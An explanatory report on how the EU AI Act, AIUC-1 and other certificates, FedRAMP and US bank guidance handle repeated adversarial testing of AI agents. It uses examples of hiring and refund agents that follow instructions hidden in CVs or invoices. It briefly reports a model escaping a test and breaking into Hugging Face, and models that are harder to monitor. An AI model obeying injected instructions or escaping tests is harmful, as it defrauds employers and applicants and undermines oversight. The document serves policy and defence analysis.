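If the agent discriminated against older applicants, the vendor would probably have to report it, and within two days if it happened across several countries. A successful white-text attack might never lead to a report, because losing a job to someone who cheated is unfair to the best candidate but doesn't clearly breach a fundamental right. Failed attacks are not incidents, so these reports won't show authorities how often people try.

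### Does the Act require repeated attacks?

None of these provisions plainly requires the vendor to keep attacking its own agent. Article 9 comes fairly close, since it describes risk management as a continuous process with regular reviews over the system's life. But its testing rule covers development and, "in any event", the time before release, and after that the article relies on monitoring data. A vendor that releases a new version every month would presumably test every month, but one that doesn't update its agent could stop testing even as attackers improve.

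Article 15 supports a broader reading because it requires the agent to stay secure throughout its life. The vendor probably can't know in the agent's second year that it still resists current attacks without trying some. But the article requires a result and leaves the method to the vendor, which could point to its filters, its monitoring and the agent's limited permissions. After a successful attack, an authority might well ask why the vendor had stopped testing, and that risk will persuade some vendors to keep testing.

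Article 17 comes closest to requiring continuous adversarial testing. It says the provider's quality management system must set out the tests to be run before, during and after development, and how often. However, the provider decides which tests to include, and a yearly accuracy check would seem to satisfy the wording.

The Cyber Resilience Act is another possible route. Under a rule that the 2026 amendment repeats in the AI Act, high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also count as meeting those of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security, but it sets no interval and doesn't specify attacks. It applies to products, so an agent that customers use only as an online service may fall outside it.

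Article 55 explicitly requires developers of the largest AI models to conduct and document "adversarial testing". This is the best evidence against an implied duty to test hiring agents in the same way. The lawmakers evidently knew how to require such testing, so it's difficult to argue that they required it for hiring agents without mentioning it.

### New dates and missing guidance

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for most Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

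The Act will apply to a hiring agent released before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redoing old products, but it also gives vendors a reason to release early and then avoid any redesign, including one that would make the agent harder to attack.

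The amendment also made the common template for post-market monitoring plans voluntary. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance that includes the template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring agents. The European Parliament and Council argue that a voluntary template lets providers tailor their monitoring. It will also make monitoring harder to compare across vendors.

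The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), released for consultation in May, are not binding and cover only whether a system is high-risk, leaving providers' obligations to later guidelines. Nannini and colleagues noted in April that the Commission's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents. The Act doesn't define an agent, although the amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for notified bodies.

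Harmonised standards should fill some of these gaps. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's online briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). When the briefing was updated, one standard had been harmonised and the rest were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the harmonised standard covers quality management systems. It will help the vendor organise its testing schedule, but it does not ensure that the agent is hard to fool.

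The cybersecurity standard matters more for attacks. Nannini and colleagues report that as of January 2026 its working draft did not yet reflect the newest catalogues of attacks on agents, because they appeared too late. The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

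### Separate rules for the largest models

The developer that rents the model to the vendor also has duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of such models can meet their legal obligations, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

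The Code goes further towards continuous testing than the rules for hiring agents. Developers that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before release, including evaluations that try to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities and get around its safeguards. Throughout the model's life, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define, such as after a set time or when there is a change in who can use the model. After release, they gather evidence from sources such as user feedback and bug bounties, and give some independent evaluators free access to the model.

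The Code also requires a developer to update its report to the AI Office if a change materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further training and access to new tools. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. Discoveries that cast doubt on earlier evaluations can also require an update, even if the model stays the same. For its most capable models, a developer normally sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, but it can skip this if nothing relevant about the model has changed.

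The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are similar to those in Article 73, with an extra limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires developers to assign four roles within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

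These duties offer the hiring agent only limited protection. The Code concentrates on four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model could pass every evaluation for these dangers and still follow instructions written in white text in a CV. The developer also tests its model without the vendor's prompt, tools and memory.

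The Commission has started to use its powers by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

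### Too little, or too much?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries at release, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility. They doubt that these assumptions hold for agents. They give the example of a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. An improved version did much better there, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its performance in the first office was a poor predictor of its performance in the second, and a hiring agent's performance could vary as much between employers.

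They also find that the Act does relatively little to address deliberate misuse of agents, while the Code requires much more. They think regulators lack the expertise and money to oversee agents, and that occasional checks give them too few ways to intervene. These criticisms are largely right, although the Act's rules on logs, monitoring and modification do apply after the first assessment. The main weakness is that the provider usually decides what to test, what to monitor for and whether a change is substantial.

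Many companies make the opposite complaint. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. The European Parliament and Council partly agreed with the companies, writing that delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". They postponed the rules and simplified the documentation requirements for smaller companies and the quality management requirements for some of them.

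The complaint is partly justified. A small vendor has to write procedures, technical documentation and a monitoring plan before it knows what most of the standards will require. If its model supplier retires old snapshots every year, the vendor may have to repeat the whole assessment each time to keep its agent running. The vendor could avoid much of that work by planning for new models in the first assessment, but without guidelines on substantial modification, it can't be sure that an authority will accept its plan.

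Both sides could be right, because the Act can require a lot of paperwork but very little adversarial testing. Testing the agent with a few hundred new poisoned CVs every month would probably cost the vendor less than maintaining the documents, and would reveal more about whether applicants can cheat it.

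## AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2: certificates with repeat checks

AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents, requires outsiders to attack the agent at least every three months. The EU AI Act does not plainly demand this of the hiring agent's vendor. The certificate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Business buyers often see it alongside the better-known ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, advertises all three.

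Suppose the shop decides to buy a refund agent instead of maintaining its own, and the vendor sends the same three documents. The ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 documents are mainly about the vendor, and only the AIUC-1 certificate is about the agent.

### Three documents from one vendor

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. An auditor checks that the vendor has assessed its risks, given named people responsibility for them, and followed its own procedures. The certificate lasts three years. According to startiso's training course *Maintaining Compliance*, auditors typically return for shorter surveillance audits after 9 to 12 months and again after 21 to 24 months, then carry out a full audit before the certificate expires. On a surveillance visit, an auditor might ask who approved the last change to the refund agent's prompt, but would not normally test the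 agent by sending it a poisoned invoice.

The main strength of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is that national accreditation bodies check the certifiers against international rules. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, makes the certifier responsible for every decision to grant, refuse, renew or suspend a certificate. Certifiers also publish their own procedures. TÜV NORD's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* bars anyone who did the audit from deciding on a suspension.

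SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. An accounting firm examines the controls that a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the vendor might require two people to approve any change to the agent's payment permissions. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that this rule exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the auditor would check a sample of changes from the period to see whether each had two approvals.

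A Type 2 report reveals more than most certificates because it describes the auditor's tests and lists the exceptions. A buyer might learn, for example, that 2 of 25 sampled changes had only one approval. But a report can cover a period without anyone attacking the system throughout it, and Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that prompt injection falls outside the scope of SOC 2.

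| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiners check | How the company manages AI | The company's controls over systems and data | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| When | Full audit every three years, two surveillance audits in between | On one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | Yearly audit, with attacks and other tests at least every three months |
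| Who | An accredited certification body | An accounting firm | An auditor accredited by AIUC checks the controls, and AIUC tests the agent |
| What the buyer sees | A certificate | A report with the auditor's opinion and any exceptions | A certificate or badge, and the audit report if the vendor shares it |
| What follows a failure | Correction, or suspension and eventually withdrawal | An exception in the report, or a qualified opinion | A repair, with no stated effect on the certificate |

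### Inside the AIUC-1 standard

AIUC attached the full 15 July 2026 version of AIUC-1's requirements and controls to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
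| Security | 10 | Have the agent tested against prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Test changes before releasing them |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from misusing its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a new model |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement has controls, which the standard divides into things a company should do and things it may do. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultant's listing for an earlier version, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Some whole requirements are also optional, including real-time intervention by users and monitoring the agent's behaviour across its main risks. The requirements that apply depend on the agent. An internal agent with little access to data faces fewer than a customer-service agent with access to sensitive records, according to CompliancePoint's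 *What is AIUC-1*, and the company settles the list with its auditor.

AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The vendor would have to show that the agent can call only approved tools, that its transactions are limited in rate or value, and that the vendor logs every call. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. An outside tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or read restricted data.

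Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing. They cover adversarial attacks, harmful output, output outside the agent's job, invented facts, misuse of tools, and any other high risks the company identified. The controls on adversarial testing give structured red teaming, prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls as examples, and require testing at least once a quarter. But the standard doesn't set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum success rate. Two certified refund agents could therefore differ tenfold in how often a poisoned invoice works on them, and the shop would have to read both reports to find out.

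AIUC revises the standard every quarter, much faster than the committees that write international standards. The July version has two requirements that are missing from CompliancePoint's list, one on leaked credentials such as passwords and one on the security of code that agents write. Frequent revisions help testers keep up with attackers, but a certificate issued in August 2026 could still be valid after four more updates. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells customer-service agents, advises buyers to ask which version the auditor used.

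### What happens between the yearly audits?

The certificate is valid for twelve months. Fin and CompliancePoint both say that the company must have its agent tested at least every three months to keep the certificate valid, which suggests that a missed test would end it. The July text of the standard doesn't confirm this. It has no grace period, no suspension procedure and no requirement to tell customers that a test is overdue.

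AIUC-1 also doesn't specify how a failed test affects the certificate. Its controls require the company to assign each finding an owner and a deadline based on its severity, track the repair, and keep records. A vendor whose agent paid half of the poisoned invoices in March would have to fix the problem, but under the standard's text it could still display the badge in April. AIUC's filing cites a separate web page about maintaining certification, so AIUC may have rules outside the standard, and the shop should ask for them in writing. Other schemes publish such rules. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud authorisation programme, published the number of services that failed a quarterly check in July 2026 and announced steps towards revoking their certification.

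The standard requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval, and it lists the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt and the addition or removal of guardrails. The company must test these changes itself before release, but they don't trigger a test by outsiders. If the vendor moves its refund agent to a cheaper model the day after a quarterly test, outsiders might not attack the new version for almost three months. Even if quarterly tests caught every fault, they would take 45 days on average to find a new one.

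Silent updates could go without even the internal test, because the vendor hasn't chosen a new model and so has none to approve. The standard's list does include other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% change in test performance. But the vendor would notice such a change only if it were already running tests, and the 10% example is a poor guide for attacks. If the success rate of poisoned invoices rose from 0.5% to 5%, thieves would succeed ten times as often, but the share of attacks the agent resisted would fall from 99.5% to 95%, a drop of less than 5%.

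AIUC recommends a stricter approach for banks. Its filing urges the Financial Stability Board to link material changes to a targeted reassessment. These include new model versions, tools, permissions and memory, as well as changes in the threat environment, which would cover a newly published attack on an agent that hasn't changed. AIUC's own standard relies on the quarterly test to cover such attacks.

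HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, requires a company to run security assessments such as red teaming before it deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year afterwards. This catches a bad model sooner than AIUC-1's outside tests would, but an unchanged agent could go a year without being tested against new attacks. A standard could easily require both kinds of testing. A sample HITRUST certificate letter lists the conditions the company must meet for the certificate to stay valid for its one-year term, and says there will be an investigation if the company doesn't meet them.

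AIUC-1 doesn't require anyone to publish test results. According to Fin, a certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its website and a detailed audit report that includes the results. The standard calls for restricted access to test records. This is reasonable because a list of successful attacks would help attackers, but it doesn't justify withholding the success rate, the number of attempts or the date of the last test. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, began letting certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. The mark makes it easier to check that a company holds the certificate, but the announcement doesn't mention test results.

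### Reading a certificate's scope

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, treats an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but offers several cautions. One is about scope. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. The shop should look for specific tools and model versions in the report, because a vague phrase such as "the agent" usually means that the certificate doesn't cover what the customer will really use. (AIUC did propose a definition of an agent to the Financial Stability Board, but its own requirements don't include one.)

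Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, where the examiner has to rely on judgement. The July text supports this most clearly for society, where both requirements allow a company to "implement or document" guardrails and the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. A vendor that rents its model could meet them without testing anything. The warning applies less to safety, where three of the twelve requirements call for outside tests, though others, such as drawing up a list of risks, are mostly paperwork.

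The yearly certificate doesn't reflect the latest quarterly test either, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the evidence from it.

The accounting firm KPMG, for example, had a single product certified, a platform called aIQ Capture. KPMG reported that the platform had gone through more than 900 technical tests, according to CFO Dive. The tests included checks for invented facts, conversations about high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. KPMG said they revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities.

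These are KPMG's claims, and they leave out most of what a buyer would need to calculate a failure rate. Even if the agent resisted every prompt injection, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1% if 300 of the tests were independent injections, but 3% if only 100 were. Testers may also have graded some successful attacks as minor, so the absence of major vulnerabilities doesn't mean that every attack failed. Other certified companies give larger but vaguer numbers. Fieldguide refers to thousands of adversarial scenarios, and ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* refers to thousands of simulations, but these might be a few dozen distinct attacks reworded many times.

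### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Its insurance covers losses from an agent's invented facts, leaked data, harmful output, intellectual property infringement and faulty tool use. The audit determines the terms. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, safer agents get a better deal, and AIUC won't insure riskier ones until they are fixed.

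AIUC therefore has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman, which became the first accredited auditor in February 2026, says AIUC also helps applicants fix gaps before it tests them. The international rules for management-system certifiers forbid them to advise companies on the systems they certify, because a certifier would find it awkward to reject a fix it had designed. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant.

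The auditors do provide a partial check. Sensiba, an accounting firm that gained full accreditation in November 2026, says that auditors must review the agent's production code, settings and logs. But the auditors depend on AIUC for accreditation, and they don't run the attacks. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* states that BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits only the operational controls. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser notes the same problem with SOC 2, where firms compete for repeat business and some promise "fast and easy" audits.

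Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, because an insurer that certifies a weak refund agent may have to pay for the refunds, whereas a rating agency lost nothing directly when a bond it had overrated defaulted.

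The strength of that incentive depends on details that buyers don't normally see. In an invented example, careless testing raises the yearly chance of a $1 million claim from 2% to 4%. If AIUC bears the whole loss, each carelessly tested client costs it an extra $20,000 a year on average, which should be enough to make it careful. If AIUC has passed 90% of the risk to other insurers, the extra cost is only $2,000, and the income from one more client could easily outweigh that. If the client buys a certificate without insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay. ElevenLabs advertises its certification "with AI Insurance", which implies that some companies are certified without being insured.

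An insurer can also certify a weak agent and charge more for the policy or exclude some losses. The shop might then learn more from the price and exclusions than from the certificate. The policy may not cover the shop's losses if it protects the vendor and the vendor's contract makes the shop responsible for wrongly paid refunds. Before relying on the founders' argument, the shop should ask whether AIUC insures this agent, for how much, how much of the risk AIUC keeps, and who can claim.

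Insurers can also misjudge risk when their own money is at stake. Before 2008, AIG sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities and underestimated the risk so badly that it needed a government rescue. Agents present a similar danger because many run on the same few models, so one new attack could work on many insured agents in the same week. AIUC warns the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC's own tests, because if they lack a particular kind of attack, every AIUC-1 certificate has the same gap.

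The insurance is a point in AIUC's favour, but separating the roles would give stronger protection. AIUC could keep selling cover and let accredited outside firms run the attacks, much as independent auditors already check the controls. The standard's wording would allow this, since it calls for companies to appoint expert third parties and keep records of their independence. AIUC does disclose its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board, and says certificates should inform an institution's judgement and never replace it.

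### The accountants' version

In October 2026 the AICPA announced that it and AIUC would offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of these systems' business risks (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

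Combining the two makes sense because each covers a gap in the other. A SOC 2 report can show that the vendor followed its approval process for every change to the refund agent, and AIUC-1's tests can show whether the approved agent resists poisoned invoices. Accounting firms also follow independence rules and have other accountants review their work. That review system has needed attention lately, and the AICPA recently issued guidance to help reviewers identify quality risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA is also consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria until mid-January.

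The partnership will probably improve AIUC-1's reputation more than its independence, unless it changes who runs the attacks, decides on the certificate and sells the insurance. If AIUC still does all three, its main conflict of interest remains even if an accountant signs the control audit.

### Do certified agents fail less often?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of certified and uncertified agents for any of the three schemes. Certified companies report that testing led to repairs, and Sensiba describes fixing weaknesses before certification as a normal part of the process. These repairs probably do at least some good. But a repair that stops the tester's attack may not stop the next one, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they retested 12 defences.

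A simple comparison would also be hard to interpret. Companies that pay for a certificate probably already have better security staff, so their agents might fail less often even if the certificate had no effect. But they may also report more incidents because they keep better logs.

The study would also need to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of uncertified agents have a serious incident each year, and certification halves that to 5%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 430 agents in each group for a year. Few outsiders could collect that much data. AIUC is better placed because it has test results and will have insurance claims for the same agents. It could publish how many agents failed their first quarterly test, how long the repairs took, and whether the agents with the best test results later had fewer claims. That last comparison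 would show whether the tests predict costly failures, and it wouldn't need an uncertified group.

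## United States: cloud authorisation, bank models and NIST's monitoring report

The US government has no general certificate for AI agents, but it checks much of the software that agents run on. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent wants to sell it to a federal agency that refunds cancelled campsite bookings. Because the agent runs on cloud computers that the agency doesn't own, the vendor would generally need approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. A large bank that wanted the same agent to refund overdraft fees would instead look to guidance from its supervisors.

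### FedRAMP's older route

The older route to approval is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue of security controls it draws on. The vendor documents how it meets each control, and a service of moderate sensitivity has more than 300. An independent assessor tests the controls, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence. In May 2026 FedRAMP started calling its approvals certifications and replaced the low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D.

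After approval, the vendor scans its systems every month for known vulnerabilities and reports the results, along with a list of weaknesses it hasn't repaired. Once a year an assessor retests some of the controls and runs a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. The vendor used to request approval before making a significant change. Under the rules released in June 2026, FedRAMP sorts changes into categories and asks vendors for notifications instead of requests. This saves time, but an agency may now only be notified of a change it could once have refused.

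A vendor that breaks the rules may have to file a corrective action plan and can lose its certification. Since July 2026, the public marketplace of certified services has shown which services are under such a plan and the history of each certification.

The monthly scan does little to protect the campsite agency from poisoned invoices. It checks the vendor's software for known flaws, such as an out-of-date web server, and instructions hidden in an invoice as white text on a white page don't exploit any of those flaws.

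### Did the monthly checks work?

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in December 2019 that FedRAMP's process for monitoring the security of approved services was limited. It also found that 15 of the 24 large agencies it surveyed had used some cloud services without going through FedRAMP.

FedRAMP's present leaders are harsher about the old programme, which FedRAMP (2025) described as having been in crisis, with reviews that took more than a year and only about 350 approved services in 13 years. Nearly the entire staff had to work on the backlog before final reviews came down to under 30 days. Teuscher (2025), an outside practitioner, similarly concluded in *Automating the RMF* that manual, point-in-time assessment had struggled to keep pace with cloud software. The programme's budget also fell from $22 million to $11 million in one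 year, and it lost about 50 people, leaving 28, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025).

Slow approvals don't show that the checks after approval failed, but a 2025 incident bears directly on that question. FedRAMP tried to contact vendors about an emergency order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but its messages systematically failed to arrive because vendors had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. The government couldn't reach many of these vendors even though they had been filing monthly reports.

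FedRAMP responded with a quarterly test in which it sends each vendor a message and asks for a reply. In July 2026, it heard back about 652 services but not about ten others, even after emailing their sales contacts and asking their government customers for help. It gave the vendors of those ten until 4 August to produce a plan or lose their certification. The test shows only whether vendors respond to messages, but it takes little effort, is repeated and carries a stated penalty, and it measures something the monthly reports had missed.

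On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered agencies to fix vulnerabilities according to how exposed and exploitable they are. FedRAMP (2026) announced six days later that the monthly scanning most Rev5 services relied on was "insufficient" to meet the order.

The old system's critics are also the people replacing it, so their account may be too gloomy. None of this evidence shows whether services under continuous monitoring had fewer breaches than they would otherwise have had. Official cost figures are also missing. FedRAMP proposed that vendors report their assessment costs but dropped the idea in February 2026 after public comments.

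### Evidence that a computer can check

The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, relies much more on software to collect and check the evidence. A vendor shows that it achieves a smaller set of outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, instead of describing hundreds of controls. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that, wherever reasonable, a vendor changes its systems by installing a new, numbered version instead of altering the running system by hand. Another is that the vendor persistently tests changes.

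According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, FedRAMP's second pilot required automated checks for at least 70% of the indicators, and evidence that both people and computers could read. A vendor might write a program that checks each night whether every administrator's account requires a second login step, and publish the result in a standard format. An agency's software could then read the result, so staff wouldn't have to look for it in a long document.

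A faulty automated check can report success every night, so in the pilot rules FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to check the programs themselves, including whether they were effective and complete. Rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June also require a vendor applying for certification to submit a package that it has verified within the previous seven days.

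The numbered versions would help with the chain of custody, because the vendor could show which harness was running on a given day, but they don't cover a rented model that its developer updates under the same name. Since November 2026, the marketplace has listed the outside services that each product depends on and whether FedRAMP has certified them, so the campsite agency could see who supplies the agent's model, though not necessarily which snapshot.

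Most of the timetable below comes from FedRAMP's log and notices. *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), an update from the consultancy Lazarus Alliance, reports the delay to the Class D pilot.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | GSA announces a new direction for FedRAMP |
| 6 March 2026 | First approvals in the moderate-level pilot, which drew 14 submissions |
| 24 June 2026 | FedRAMP releases consolidated rules for both routes |
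| 2 November 2026 | First full 20x certification at Class C |
| 1 December 2026 | FedRAMP announces steps to close out Rev5 certifications |
| 7 December 2026 | New vulnerability rules become mandatory for every certified service |
| January 2027 | Pilot for Class D, the most sensitive level, due to begin |
| 7 March 2027 | Grace period for the vulnerability rules ends, and FedRAMP starts revoking certifications |

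FedRAMP concluded from the moderate-level pilot that vendors could build the automated checks into their existing tools, and that reviews went faster when vendors had clearly defined what would count as a failure. These findings are useful for running assessments, but the first full certification is only a month old, so it is too early to tell whether 20x services will stay more secure.

### A faster queue for AI services

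GSA lets some conversational AI services go through FedRAMP review ahead of others, and FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its priority list in September 2025. *GSA to prioritize select AI models for FedRAMP approval* lists five conditions. The service must have the security features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on, and must guarantee that customers' data stays in their own environment. At least five major agencies must want it, or the government's council of chief information officers must recommend it. It must be available through an existing federal purchasing schedule, and the vendor must be able to meet the 20x standards within two months.

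These conditions are all sensible for a chatbot that staff use to draft letters, but none concerns how often the model follows instructions hidden in a document, which is what the campsite agency most needs to know about an agent that pays out money.

### A warning to slow vendors

On 23 July 2026, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, addressed vendors at a conference in Washington. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Waterman saw the break-in as proof that attacks could now move faster than human security teams. Some companies had complained that they lacked the staff to deal with a known, exploitable flaw within days. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that Waterman told them, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace."

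He announced no new enforcement that day, but the rules he defended set deadlines. If attackers can reach one of the most serious flaws over the internet and are likely to exploit it, the vendor must begin reducing the risk within two or four days, depending on the possible harm. Vendors on the 20x route must also verify the state of their automated systems at least every three days. If a check is certain to catch a fault, checking every three days cuts the average time to detect it from 15 days under monthly scanning to a day and a half.

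FedRAMP also tells vendors to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This is a good rule for AI agents, because an attacker who finds one message that works can send it to every agency that uses the same product.

It is less clear whether a poisoned invoice counts as a vulnerability under these rules. It arrives over the internet, it can be exploited, and Nextgov describes the rules as covering security weaknesses in general, so a strict assessor could reasonably include it. The vendor could not then promise a complete fix, but the rules accept measures that reduce the risk. Lowering the refund limit or sending every refund to a clerk would take minutes and probably meet the two-day deadline.

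### What bank supervisors left out

Banks have had something like continuous testing for longer than most industries. A bank might use a statistical model to predict that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, and it will lose money if the real figure is 6%. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on this problem.

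Under SR 11-7, banks were to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. These validators were to examine its design and assumptions, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes. Banks were to review every model at least once a year and validate it again after a material change. SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, but banks spent heavily to follow it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions complaints that supervisors' expectations had become more prescriptive than intended, especially for small community banks.

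The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas that validation generally comes before a model's first use and that monitoring continues as customers, products and markets change. The new text sets no yearly minimum, and the timing depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data the bank has. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime.

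The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the right controls. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) repeats the exclusion. Banks therefore have federal guidance on validating a model that predicts defaults, but not on validating an agent that can refund customers' fees.

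There is a case for excluding agents. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a bank can compare an estimate of 3% with the defaults that follow. An agent's decision to pay a refund doesn't come with an estimate to check, and forcing agents into the old process could have produced yearly paperwork with little information about attacks. But the agencies provided no alternative process for agents. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to work out their own rules for agents.

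According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request only collects comments, so any guidance would take longer. In October 2026, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) still described agentic systems as a gap in the federal guidance.

### An agent that rewrites its own rules

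Akhtyamov points out that model-risk rules are written for a numbered version with an owner, a test result and an approval, and that an agent that keeps modifying itself has none of these. Akhtyamov proposes freezing the model and letting the agent change only its harness, one recorded edit at a time. Before an edit takes effect, it must show a statistically clear improvement on past cases and break no more than 0.5% of those the current version gets right.

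Akhtyamov tried this in a simulation of a bank's screening system, which flags customers whose names or owners suggest a legal risk. Partway through, the rules changed so that the old settings flagged too many customers. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they saw all the false alarms and very few of the misses.

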